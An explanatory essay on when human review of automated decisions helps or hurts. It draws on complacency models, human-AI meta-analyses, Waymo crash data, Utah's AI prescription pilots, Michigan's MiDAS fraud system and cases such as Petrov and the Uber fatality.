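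A system that only points out suspected errors gives its reviewer an easier job. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for the US food-benefit programme and assumes that 80 per cent of its flags mark real errors. Because the other 20 per cent are false, staff who review the flags reduce errors if they are only slightly more than four times as likely to dismiss a false flag as a true one. Their skill at correcting errors still matters, because a failed correction also takes up time. In the simulation, combining AI flags with ordinary review meets the error target in 27 jurisdictions when staff correct flagged errors more successfully, and in 24 when they do so less successfully.

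### A better system and a worse team

Suppose the department replaces its system with a more accurate one. The old system was wrong on 4 per cent of claims, and officers caught 70 per cent of its errors while overturning 0.2 per cent of its correct recommendations. In 10,000 claims they missed 120 errors and added 19, for a total of about 139. The new system is wrong on 2 per cent, and officers relax because they seldom see it fail. Their catch rate drops to 10 per cent and their false-override rate to 0.1 per cent. They now miss 180 errors and add 10, for a total of about 190.

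The new system makes about half as many errors as the old one, but over a third more errors reach claimants because officers now miss 90 per cent of them, up from 30 per cent. Halving p reduces the errors that get through only if the share that officers miss less than doubles. For the department to benefit, officers would have had to catch more than about 35 per cent of the new system's errors. The department might not notice the problem, because officers still catch a few errors and the supplier's figures correctly show that the system is more accurate.

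These figures are invented, but economists have modelled why people might behave this way. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an employee and an AI each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The AI succeeds with probability E. The employee chooses her own probability of success, and a higher one takes more effort. If she has the final say, she picks her favourite project when she has found it and otherwise takes the AI's recommendation. As E rises, she loses less by not looking, so she puts in less effort.

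In a simple version of the model, the employee's probability of success is 1 − βE, where E is the AI's probability of success and β is the value to her of the AI's choice as a fraction of the value of her own. Suppose β is 0.8 and her favourite project is worth 0.8 to the employer, whose own favourite is worth 1. Without an AI, she always finds her project and the employer gets 0.8. With an AI that succeeds half the time, her probability of success falls to 0.6, and the employer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68. The employer gains from the AI only if it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time.

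Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do better with a less reliable AI than with the best one available. The employer may also prefer an AI biased against the employee's interests, which they call "antagonistic AI", because she will work harder to avoid its recommendations. If her effort responds little to the AI's quality, or the AI is nearly perfect, the employer should want the best one available. In the basic model, though, the AI either finds the right project or recommends nothing, so the employee never follows wrong advice, and the model covers complacency but not automation bias.

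### The recruiters who "fell asleep"

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the remaining 32. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

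| | Recruiter followed the AI | Recruiter was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% |
| AI always right | 85% | 85% |

The percentages come from his regression estimates for the 32 later applications. Recruiters with no AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the stronger AI spent no more time than those with none.

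Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI led to better decisions. That finding uses a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference between the two AIs on this score is borderline (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06, depending on the controls), and the difference on the yes-or-no decisions alone could easily be due to chance. So the experiment is decent evidence that the teams lost the benefit of a ten-point improvement in the AI, but weak evidence that the improvement made their decisions worse.

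In a yes-or-no task, c (the share of a system's errors that people catch) and f (the share of its correct recommendations that they overturn) can be calculated from the system's accuracy, how often people follow it and how often they are right. By this calculation, recruiters with the weaker AI caught about 95 per cent of its errors and overturned about 31 per cent of its correct recommendations. The ratio of c to f was about 3, the break-even ratio for a system that errs a quarter of the time, so the recruiters neither helped nor harmed. With the stronger AI, c was about 52 per cent and f about 22 per cent, giving a ratio of 2.4, below the 5.7 needed to break even. A 95 per cent catch rate looks too high for people who were right 72 per cent of the time unaided, so these are loose estimates.

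Inattention seems to have been the smaller part of the problem. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes when the AI was stronger, but about seven in ten of the errors they made with it came from overruling correct advice. Even recruiters whom he had told that their AI was correct more than 99 per cent of the time overruled it on about 15 per cent of applications, and were wrong every time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found people relied too little on AI more often than too much.

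In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) argues that the employer should have removed the recruiters and accepted the stronger AI's 85 per cent. That seems right for a task that consists only of predicting a test score. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate. Dell'Acqua described them in different words as well as different numbers (one had performed "well", the other "very well"), so it is impossible to tell whether the recruiters responded to the words or the numbers.

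### What experiments find on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, a broader basis for judging the usual effect of human review than one experiment on recruiters. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

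The study compared human-AI combinations with two baselines. The combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which matters to an organisation deciding whether to give its staff an aid. They did worse than whichever of the human and the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison is closer to the one a department needs when deciding whether to keep a reviewer, since it already has the system. A supplier can truthfully say that its product improves human decisions even when the product would do better without the human.

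The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the human was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier team's experiments on two different tasks, in both of which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time.

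| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate, p, was 27 per cent in both tasks, so the difference in results came from the people. To bring the error rate on birds down to 10 per cent, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. On hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

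Results varied a great deal around the average. Decision tasks showed losses (−0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. The −0.23 also slightly understates how well the combinations performed, because they were compared with whichever baseline scored higher, and that choice favours a baseline that scored well by luck.

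Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74. The combined performance of human and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, was −0.17 without such feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with losses in studies without feedback (−0.31) and with a possible gain in studies with it (+0.30).

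None of the 74 studies randomly varied feedback, so the difference may come from something else about the studies that gave it. The objection is still serious for anyone who uses the average to argue against human review in general. It helps the benefits office less, because the office's feedback comes almost entirely from appeals, and Berger and colleagues themselves say that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Even prompt feedback did not stop doctors from believing worthless AI labels.

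A newer meta-analysis covers generative AI, which the original barely addressed. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them new to the comparison. The results were similar to the original's. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The same three researchers produced both meta-analyses, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work, in an audit they call a "sanity check". An independent replication would therefore be more useful than another update.

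Reviewers can reduce a system's errors even when they are less accurate than the system on their own. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that rules on debt cases in which the defendant has usually not responded. The assistant checks whether the filings meet each of seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using the assistant were also more accurate than unaided students on all seven, and more accurate than the assistant alone on six. On the debtor's address, for example, the assistant was wrong 11 per cent of the time and students using it were wrong 8 per cent of the time.

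The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but their lead over it was only one to three percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show it to be statistically significant. With 204 case reviews in each group, one point is about two reviews. The conditions also favoured the students, who could check a quoted passage quickly and had ten minutes for each case, while the court's attorneys average four.

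### Limits of the formula

The formula counts every overturned error as corrected, which is true only if there are two possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so f was roughly 23 per cent and c roughly 39 per cent. But people who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29 per cent of the time, so for every 100 errors, reviewers overturned about 39 and corrected about 11. With more than two possible answers, c has to be the share of errors that the reviewer corrects.

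It also treats all uncaught errors alike unless L varies between them. Worledge and colleagues had law students audit 188 default judgments. The students found that 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 per cent the creditor had asked for too much, and 32 per cent had errors that required an amended filing. A reviewer could catch nearly all the paperwork errors, miss every expired claim and still have a high c. Calculating c separately for each grade of error would fix this, but the most serious errors are often the rarest. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in the trial involved a defect that should have stopped the case.

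Often nobody learns whether a decision was correct. The researchers had drawn 92 of the 188 judgments at random from requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92, but the audit found major defects in six. Anyone who had taken the court's decisions as correct would have counted no errors. The audit needed three people per case, who spent about 14 minutes each, and their individual judgements still disagreed between 3 and 12 per cent of the time on five of the seven requirements. When auditors disagree that often, a single auditor cannot measure a false-override rate of 0.2 per cent, and a department that tests only its officers' overrides will also misjudge some of them.

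Finally, a reviewer's general skill is a poor guide to c if she and the system make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. Suppose that three of the benefits system's four daily errors come from wrong entries in the tax records, and the officer checks claims against those same records. She can then catch only one of the four errors, however careful she is, and one mistaken override a day would cancel out that gain. If the auditor also uses the tax records, every estimate of p will leave out the other three errors.

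## What is the case for full automation?

When officers approve every recommendation, their department pays their salaries but makes as many errors as the system would alone. It could save the money by letting the recommendations take effect automatically. The most careful argument for doing so applies only to very good systems. It comes from philosophers and from researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), a growing number of whom have accepted it with some reluctance.

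Proponents of full automation expect operators to relax as a system becomes more reliable. Nobody has found a way to prevent this, so they propose designing around it. In their view, a system that is nearly always right is more dangerous than a plainly unreliable one, because people keep watching the unreliable system but stop watching the better one while it still makes mistakes. If the system keeps improving, though, it eventually makes so few mistakes that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching.

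According to this argument, operators become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. The danger of that complacency also rises at first, but it falls to almost nothing near the better-than-human threshold, the level at which the system makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert on the same task.

The benefits department's figures follow the second curve. When it replaced its old system with a more accurate one, the errors that survived review rose from about 139 to about 190 in 10,000 claims. If a third system were wrong on one claim in 1,000, only 10 errors in 10,000 claims would get through, even if the officers were completely complacent and caught none of them.

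For high-stakes decisions, a department should therefore either wait for a system that passes the threshold or divide the work so that the person does more than monitor a mostly reliable system. Under this argument, it could also use a tool with flaws obvious enough to keep people alert, provided the tool gives them information they could not get themselves.

One weakness of the argument is that it conflates "better than human" with "nearly perfect". A program that predicted the rulings of the US Supreme Court was right 75 per cent of the time, while a group of 83 legal experts managed 60 per cent. Anyone who accepted all the program's predictions would still be wrong about a quarter of the rulings. At that error rate, a reviewer reduces errors if she is more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong prediction as a right one, which is a modest requirement. The law students who reviewed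 default judgments seem to have improved slightly on an assistant that was more accurate than they were. So a system that beats the experts may still benefit from a reviewer, and complacency is harmless only when the remaining errors are rare or mild enough to tolerate.

### Would the department license the system to act alone?

If officers approve every recommendation the system makes, the process is in effect fully automated. A department that knows this and carries on has accepted the system's error rate, even if it has not admitted this. It should therefore ask whether it would authorize the system to decide these claims without human approval.

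An officer who no longer questions an automated system changes none of its decisions, so her presence can't make the system acceptable. If it would be acceptable without her, approving its decisions only takes up her time, and she would do more good hearing appeals. Otherwise, the department has to get her checking again, give her a different job or withdraw the system.

Anyone who wants to automate fully has to show that the system is fit to decide alone. The reviewer's uselessness, which people who want to automate often give as the reason to remove her, is no evidence of that. Suppose the benefits system wrongly refused one eligible claimant in ten and the officers approved every refusal. Their record would prove that review had failed, but it would be at least as good a reason to withdraw the system as to remove the officers.

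An officer who still catches some errors complicates the test a little. If she reduces the day's errors from four to three, the department has to ask separately whether it would license the officer and the system together at three errors a day and the system alone at four. It might reasonably say yes to both and choose between them on cost.

Removing the officer's approval click may also change what the system is used for. Each officer can approve only 200 claims a day, which limits how many decisions the system can make. Without that limit, the department might put through ten times as many claims, or add kinds of claim it had kept out of the system, and the error rate measured on the old claims may not hold for the new ones.

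### Better than which drivers?

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but it tried supervised automation first. Around 2013 Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught employees putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping at about 55 miles an hour. People in that state had lost track of what was happening around them and could not take over safely. The company dropped the supervised product and concentrated on cars that need no driver. (Uber kept supervising drivers in its test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018.)

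The footage from those cameras gave Google a reason to give up on supervision, but it didn't show that the cars could manage alone. Collecting that evidence took many more years of driving. The best independent evidence is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

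Waymo's 68 per cent lead is over everyone who drove in those places, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The better-than-human threshold requires a comparison with a proficient driver, who crashes less often than the average one, so Waymo's lead by that standard must be smaller, though these figures don't show by how much.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven relatively little, its rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. An official deciding whether to admit the cars to a new city has reason to consider how much these results vary as well as their average.

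Counting the crashes required judgement. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while self-driving companies have had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept the 22 per cent they judged a reasonable person would have reported. A different standard would have changed the result, though probably not for the more serious crashes, which are harder to overlook. Waymo had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, a larger gap than for crashes overall.

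Waymo's peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and separates eleven types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries among the main results. The company's researchers and the insurers' institute reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, although they studied much of the same driving.

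These results cover the cars Waymo used and the cities it served in the past, and it keeps changing both. To notice a decline in safety, a regulator would need continuous crash and mileage figures from every company. US companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

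### How much a clean record proves

The errors that matter most are usually the rarest, and a system can go a long time without making one even if it is no safer than a person. Let s be the chance of a severe error in any one case. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no severe error in n cases is (1 − s)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for s. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small s the answer is

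s ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo's early record shows that a short period without injuries may prove little about safety. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three injury crashes per million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later put the human rate at 2.80 per million, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had about a 6 per cent chance of completing those miles without an injury crash. The evidence was much stronger by 7.14 million miles, when Waymo's rate was 0.41 per million, or about three injury crashes where human drivers would have had twenty.

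Deaths are far rarer. At roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to company figures reported by EVwire, so even with no deaths it would have had slightly too few miles to show this. In the same figures, which are not peer-reviewed, Waymo had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about three such crashes instead of 48, which is convincing evidence about serious injuries if the count is right.

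This sort of proof would take the benefits department a lot of staff time. Suppose it wants to be confident that the system makes a disastrous mistake, such as cutting off a family with no other income, on fewer than one claim in 10,000. It needs 30,000 claims without such a mistake. Confirming that there were none, at 20 minutes for a thorough check of each claim, takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of one officer's work. If the checks find one such mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the department needs some 47,000 claims. Strictly speaking, it should start counting again whenever the supplier updates the software or the benefit rules change.

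In practice, nobody can establish the rate of very rare errors before a system goes into use. A regulator who required that rate in advance would never license anything, so regulators look for settings where errors do limited harm, or remove human review in steps and collect evidence as they go.

### An eye test with no doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The trial supporting the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The system detected about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

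The strict form of the argument would probably rule out a system that misses one case in eight for high-stakes decisions. But a false alarm leads only to an appointment with a specialist, and the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next year's test gives a second chance to find a missed case. Many people with diabetes also don't get their eyes examined every year. For them, the alternative to screening by software is no examination, so the software shouldn't be held to the accuracy of a proficient specialist.

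The trial was also a fair test of the system. It compared the system's results with the judgement of specialist graders, who had more detailed images than the software and so could find disease that its photographs did not show. The graders also worked without seeing a recommendation, so they could not simply agree with one.

### Utah removes the physician in stages

Utah is testing full automation of repeat prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this for Doctronic, whose AI answers patients' health questions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

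Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. It covers about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances, and may not start a drug or change a dose. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician at first reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Moving past this stage originally required 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines, and each group advances separately. The company also has to meet numerical benchmarks and get the state's approval. After that, the AI may send renewals straight to pharmacists, who can refer any of them to a physician.

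Utah has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an app from Nolla Health assesses a patient's acne and writes a first prescription for one of eight creams or gels. The pilot has similar stages.

| Physician's review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
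| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Afterwards, a sample | Random checks | At least 10 per cent, monthly |

The middle entry for Doctronic follows Healthesystems and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company checks only 10 per cent of cases at that stage. The difference matters a lot because a 10 per cent sample would miss nine out of ten bad renewals, whereas a physician who reviews every renewal a few days late can still call a patient and stop most of the harm from a wrong one.

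In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board demanded that Utah suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That reply is fair only if the physicians are really checking, and it will no longer be true once the pilot moves to its next stage. By then the state needs enough evidence to justify licensing the system on its own.

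The evidence so far consists mostly of agreement rates. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9 per cent. A second physician then reviewed that 9 per cent, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician to 97 per cent. Because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

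Agreement alone also doesn't show whether the system is accurate or the reviewer is compliant. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known. It would be better evidence if specialists examined a sample of these patients from scratch, without seeing its recommendation. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review, which could help if it uses this method.

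The sample is also too small to reveal rare harm. If 250 renewals in a group go out without a serious error, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2 per cent, or one in 83. The later check of 1,000 patients would lower that bound to about one in 400 if it found nothing. That may be good enough for acne cream, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it is not much reassurance about heart drugs. The state has removed one of these, flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from Doctronic's list.

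Doctronic's supporters and the medical board also disagree about what standard of physician care the AI has to beat. The company's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks a few sensible questions might well do better. The board thinks a renewal requires a fresh review of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An AI could easily beat ordinary practice and still fall short of the board's standard. The proposal's main evidence of accuracy is that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care consultations. This doesn't settle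 the disagreement, because urgent care is a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on an antidepressant.

The pilot's findings may not stay true for long. Physicians judged 31 per cent of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more cases. The company also hopes to add drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls this "scope creep": once people have accepted a system, its supplier can change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. A sensible licence would cover a particular version and list of drugs, and a tuned system would return to full review until it had its own record.

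Utah has been cautious so far. In an update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but conceded that it had no robust evidence of benefit either. After seven months, a physician was still approving every renewal. Utah seems to be applying something like the licence test, though with weaker evidence than the test requires.

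### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan removed people from a much more harmful decision without first finding out how often the system was wrong. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud by comparing claimants' records with their employers'. When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee examining the case. Claimants found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

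The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. (These percentages cover only fraud findings, so they don't give the system's error rate across all claims.) Staff involvement probably prevented some false accusations, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the error rate with staff involved was still far too high, and an agency that knew of it would have had to withdraw the system, with or without people in the loop.

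Michigan's MiDAS did not meet the basic condition for full automation, which is that the system must make considerably fewer errors than a proficient person would. Its errors were more serious because Michigan let the software make accusations and treated a claimant's silence as evidence. New Zealand's accident insurer, by contrast, designed its automated claims system so that it could accept claims but not refuse them.

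The agency could have discovered with little work that most of the system's fraud findings were false. If an experienced investigator had re-examined 20 of them in the first month, she would probably have found about 17 that were false. A sample that small is enough to expose a system that is usually wrong, although proving that a system almost never makes a severe error takes tens of thousands of cases.

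## What is the case for keeping the human?

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took part, which suggests that people can be worth keeping even where they do the job badly. Those who want to keep them give four main reasons. A person may stop a disaster that the machine can't recognise. Someone has to answer for the decision. The people it affects may have a claim to a human who can hear their reasons, and somebody has to be able to take over if the system fails. All four are good reasons to employ an officer who reads the files, though it is less obvious that they justify employing one who approves all 200 recommendations.

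### Disasters that nobody planned for

Designers can test a system only against failures they have thought of, while a person may notice that something is wrong without having a rule for it. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a command centre for satellites used to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of its alert as "highest". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had landed after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alert.

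Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview 30 years later, he recalled that a separate group of radar operators had told him they saw no missiles. He was also suspicious that the alert had come so strongly and clearly through 28 or 29 layers of checks. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, 'The Man Who Saved the World,' Dies at 77* (2017), the system was fairly new and he did not completely trust it. His training had also taught him to expect an all-out attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives this as his main reason, since nobody would try to cripple the Soviet Union with five missiles.

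Petrov knew what a real attack ought to look like, and he had a second source of information that did not depend on the satellites. The benefits officer has little of either. Petrov also had no long run of correct alarms to lull him, because the United States had never attacked, whereas the officer sees about 196 correct recommendations a day. Petrov is therefore a poor example of someone who stayed alert despite years of watching a machine be right.

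He wasn't sure of himself either, and later put the odds at 50–50. Let q be the chance that a particular output is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows about it. With L and M still the harms from an uncaught error and a mistaken reversal, she should overturn it if

qL > (1 − q)M

At even odds, this means overturning whenever L is larger than M. Petrov could reasonably think it was, because a false report might have helped to start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real attack would have delayed his superiors' warning by a few minutes, until ground radar picked up the missiles. The officer's q for a typical claim is only 0.02, so she should overturn it only if L is more than 49 times M. She needs a particular reason to think a given claim is unlike the others, and she can find one only by examining the claim.

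A single success is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when the case became famous because it ended well. Petrov believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. If so, having a duty officer gave little protection in itself, and the Soviet Union was lucky that Petrov was on shift. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, contrast him with the American crews of Patriot missile batteries who had the final say over firing in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft. Specialists also disagree about how close the world came to war. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm before any decision, and some specialists doubt that the Soviet leadership would have launched anything before bombs had exploded on its territory.

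People who can override a machine will sometimes override one that is right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Automatic controls started emergency pumps, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Their grounds for doubting the machine must have seemed as good as Petrov's, but his second source happened to be accurate.

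Some machines also override people, and do it well. US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system has been credited with saving 13 pilots since 2014. It intervenes only after a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely interferes with a mission. But its designers knew exactly which disaster they had to prevent. The F-16 system is a reason to prefer automatic checks for dangers that engineers can specify, but it doesn't weaken the case for human judgement when they can't.

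The expected benefit of keeping a reviewer who no longer questions anything is the chance of an unforeseen disaster, times the chance that she catches it, times the harm it would do. If she has no chance of catching it, the benefit is zero no matter how large the harm is, though people who defend human review often stress the harm.

A defender might reply that an officer who misses ordinary mistakes would still notice a grotesque one, such as an award a hundred times the usual size. Perhaps she would, although a simple cap on payments would catch that too. But most of the physicians who classified heart sounds missed even the total failure of their AI. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, which draws on his own experiments, Spatola (2026) writes that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at detecting even obvious errors.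 So this argument for keeping the human depends on the officer's trust being calibrated to the system's reliability.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

A department cannot discipline its software, and an apology from a program is worth little to a family that has gone a month without income, so it seems right for a person to be accountable for each decision. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because holding a machine accountable does nothing for justice, but she worries about which humans get blamed.

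Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator closest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it. She calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an experimental Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The safety driver at the wheel was "on the loop" rather than in it, meaning that her job was to monitor the car and intervene if necessary, not to approve each action. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the car and the driver both failed.

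The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it changed the label it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to let the driver take over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe.

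Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, and relied on the driver instead. When Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, the car avoided it in 17 of 20 tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The simulations are the manufacturer's own, but they suggest that Uber had replaced a good safeguard with a much weaker one.

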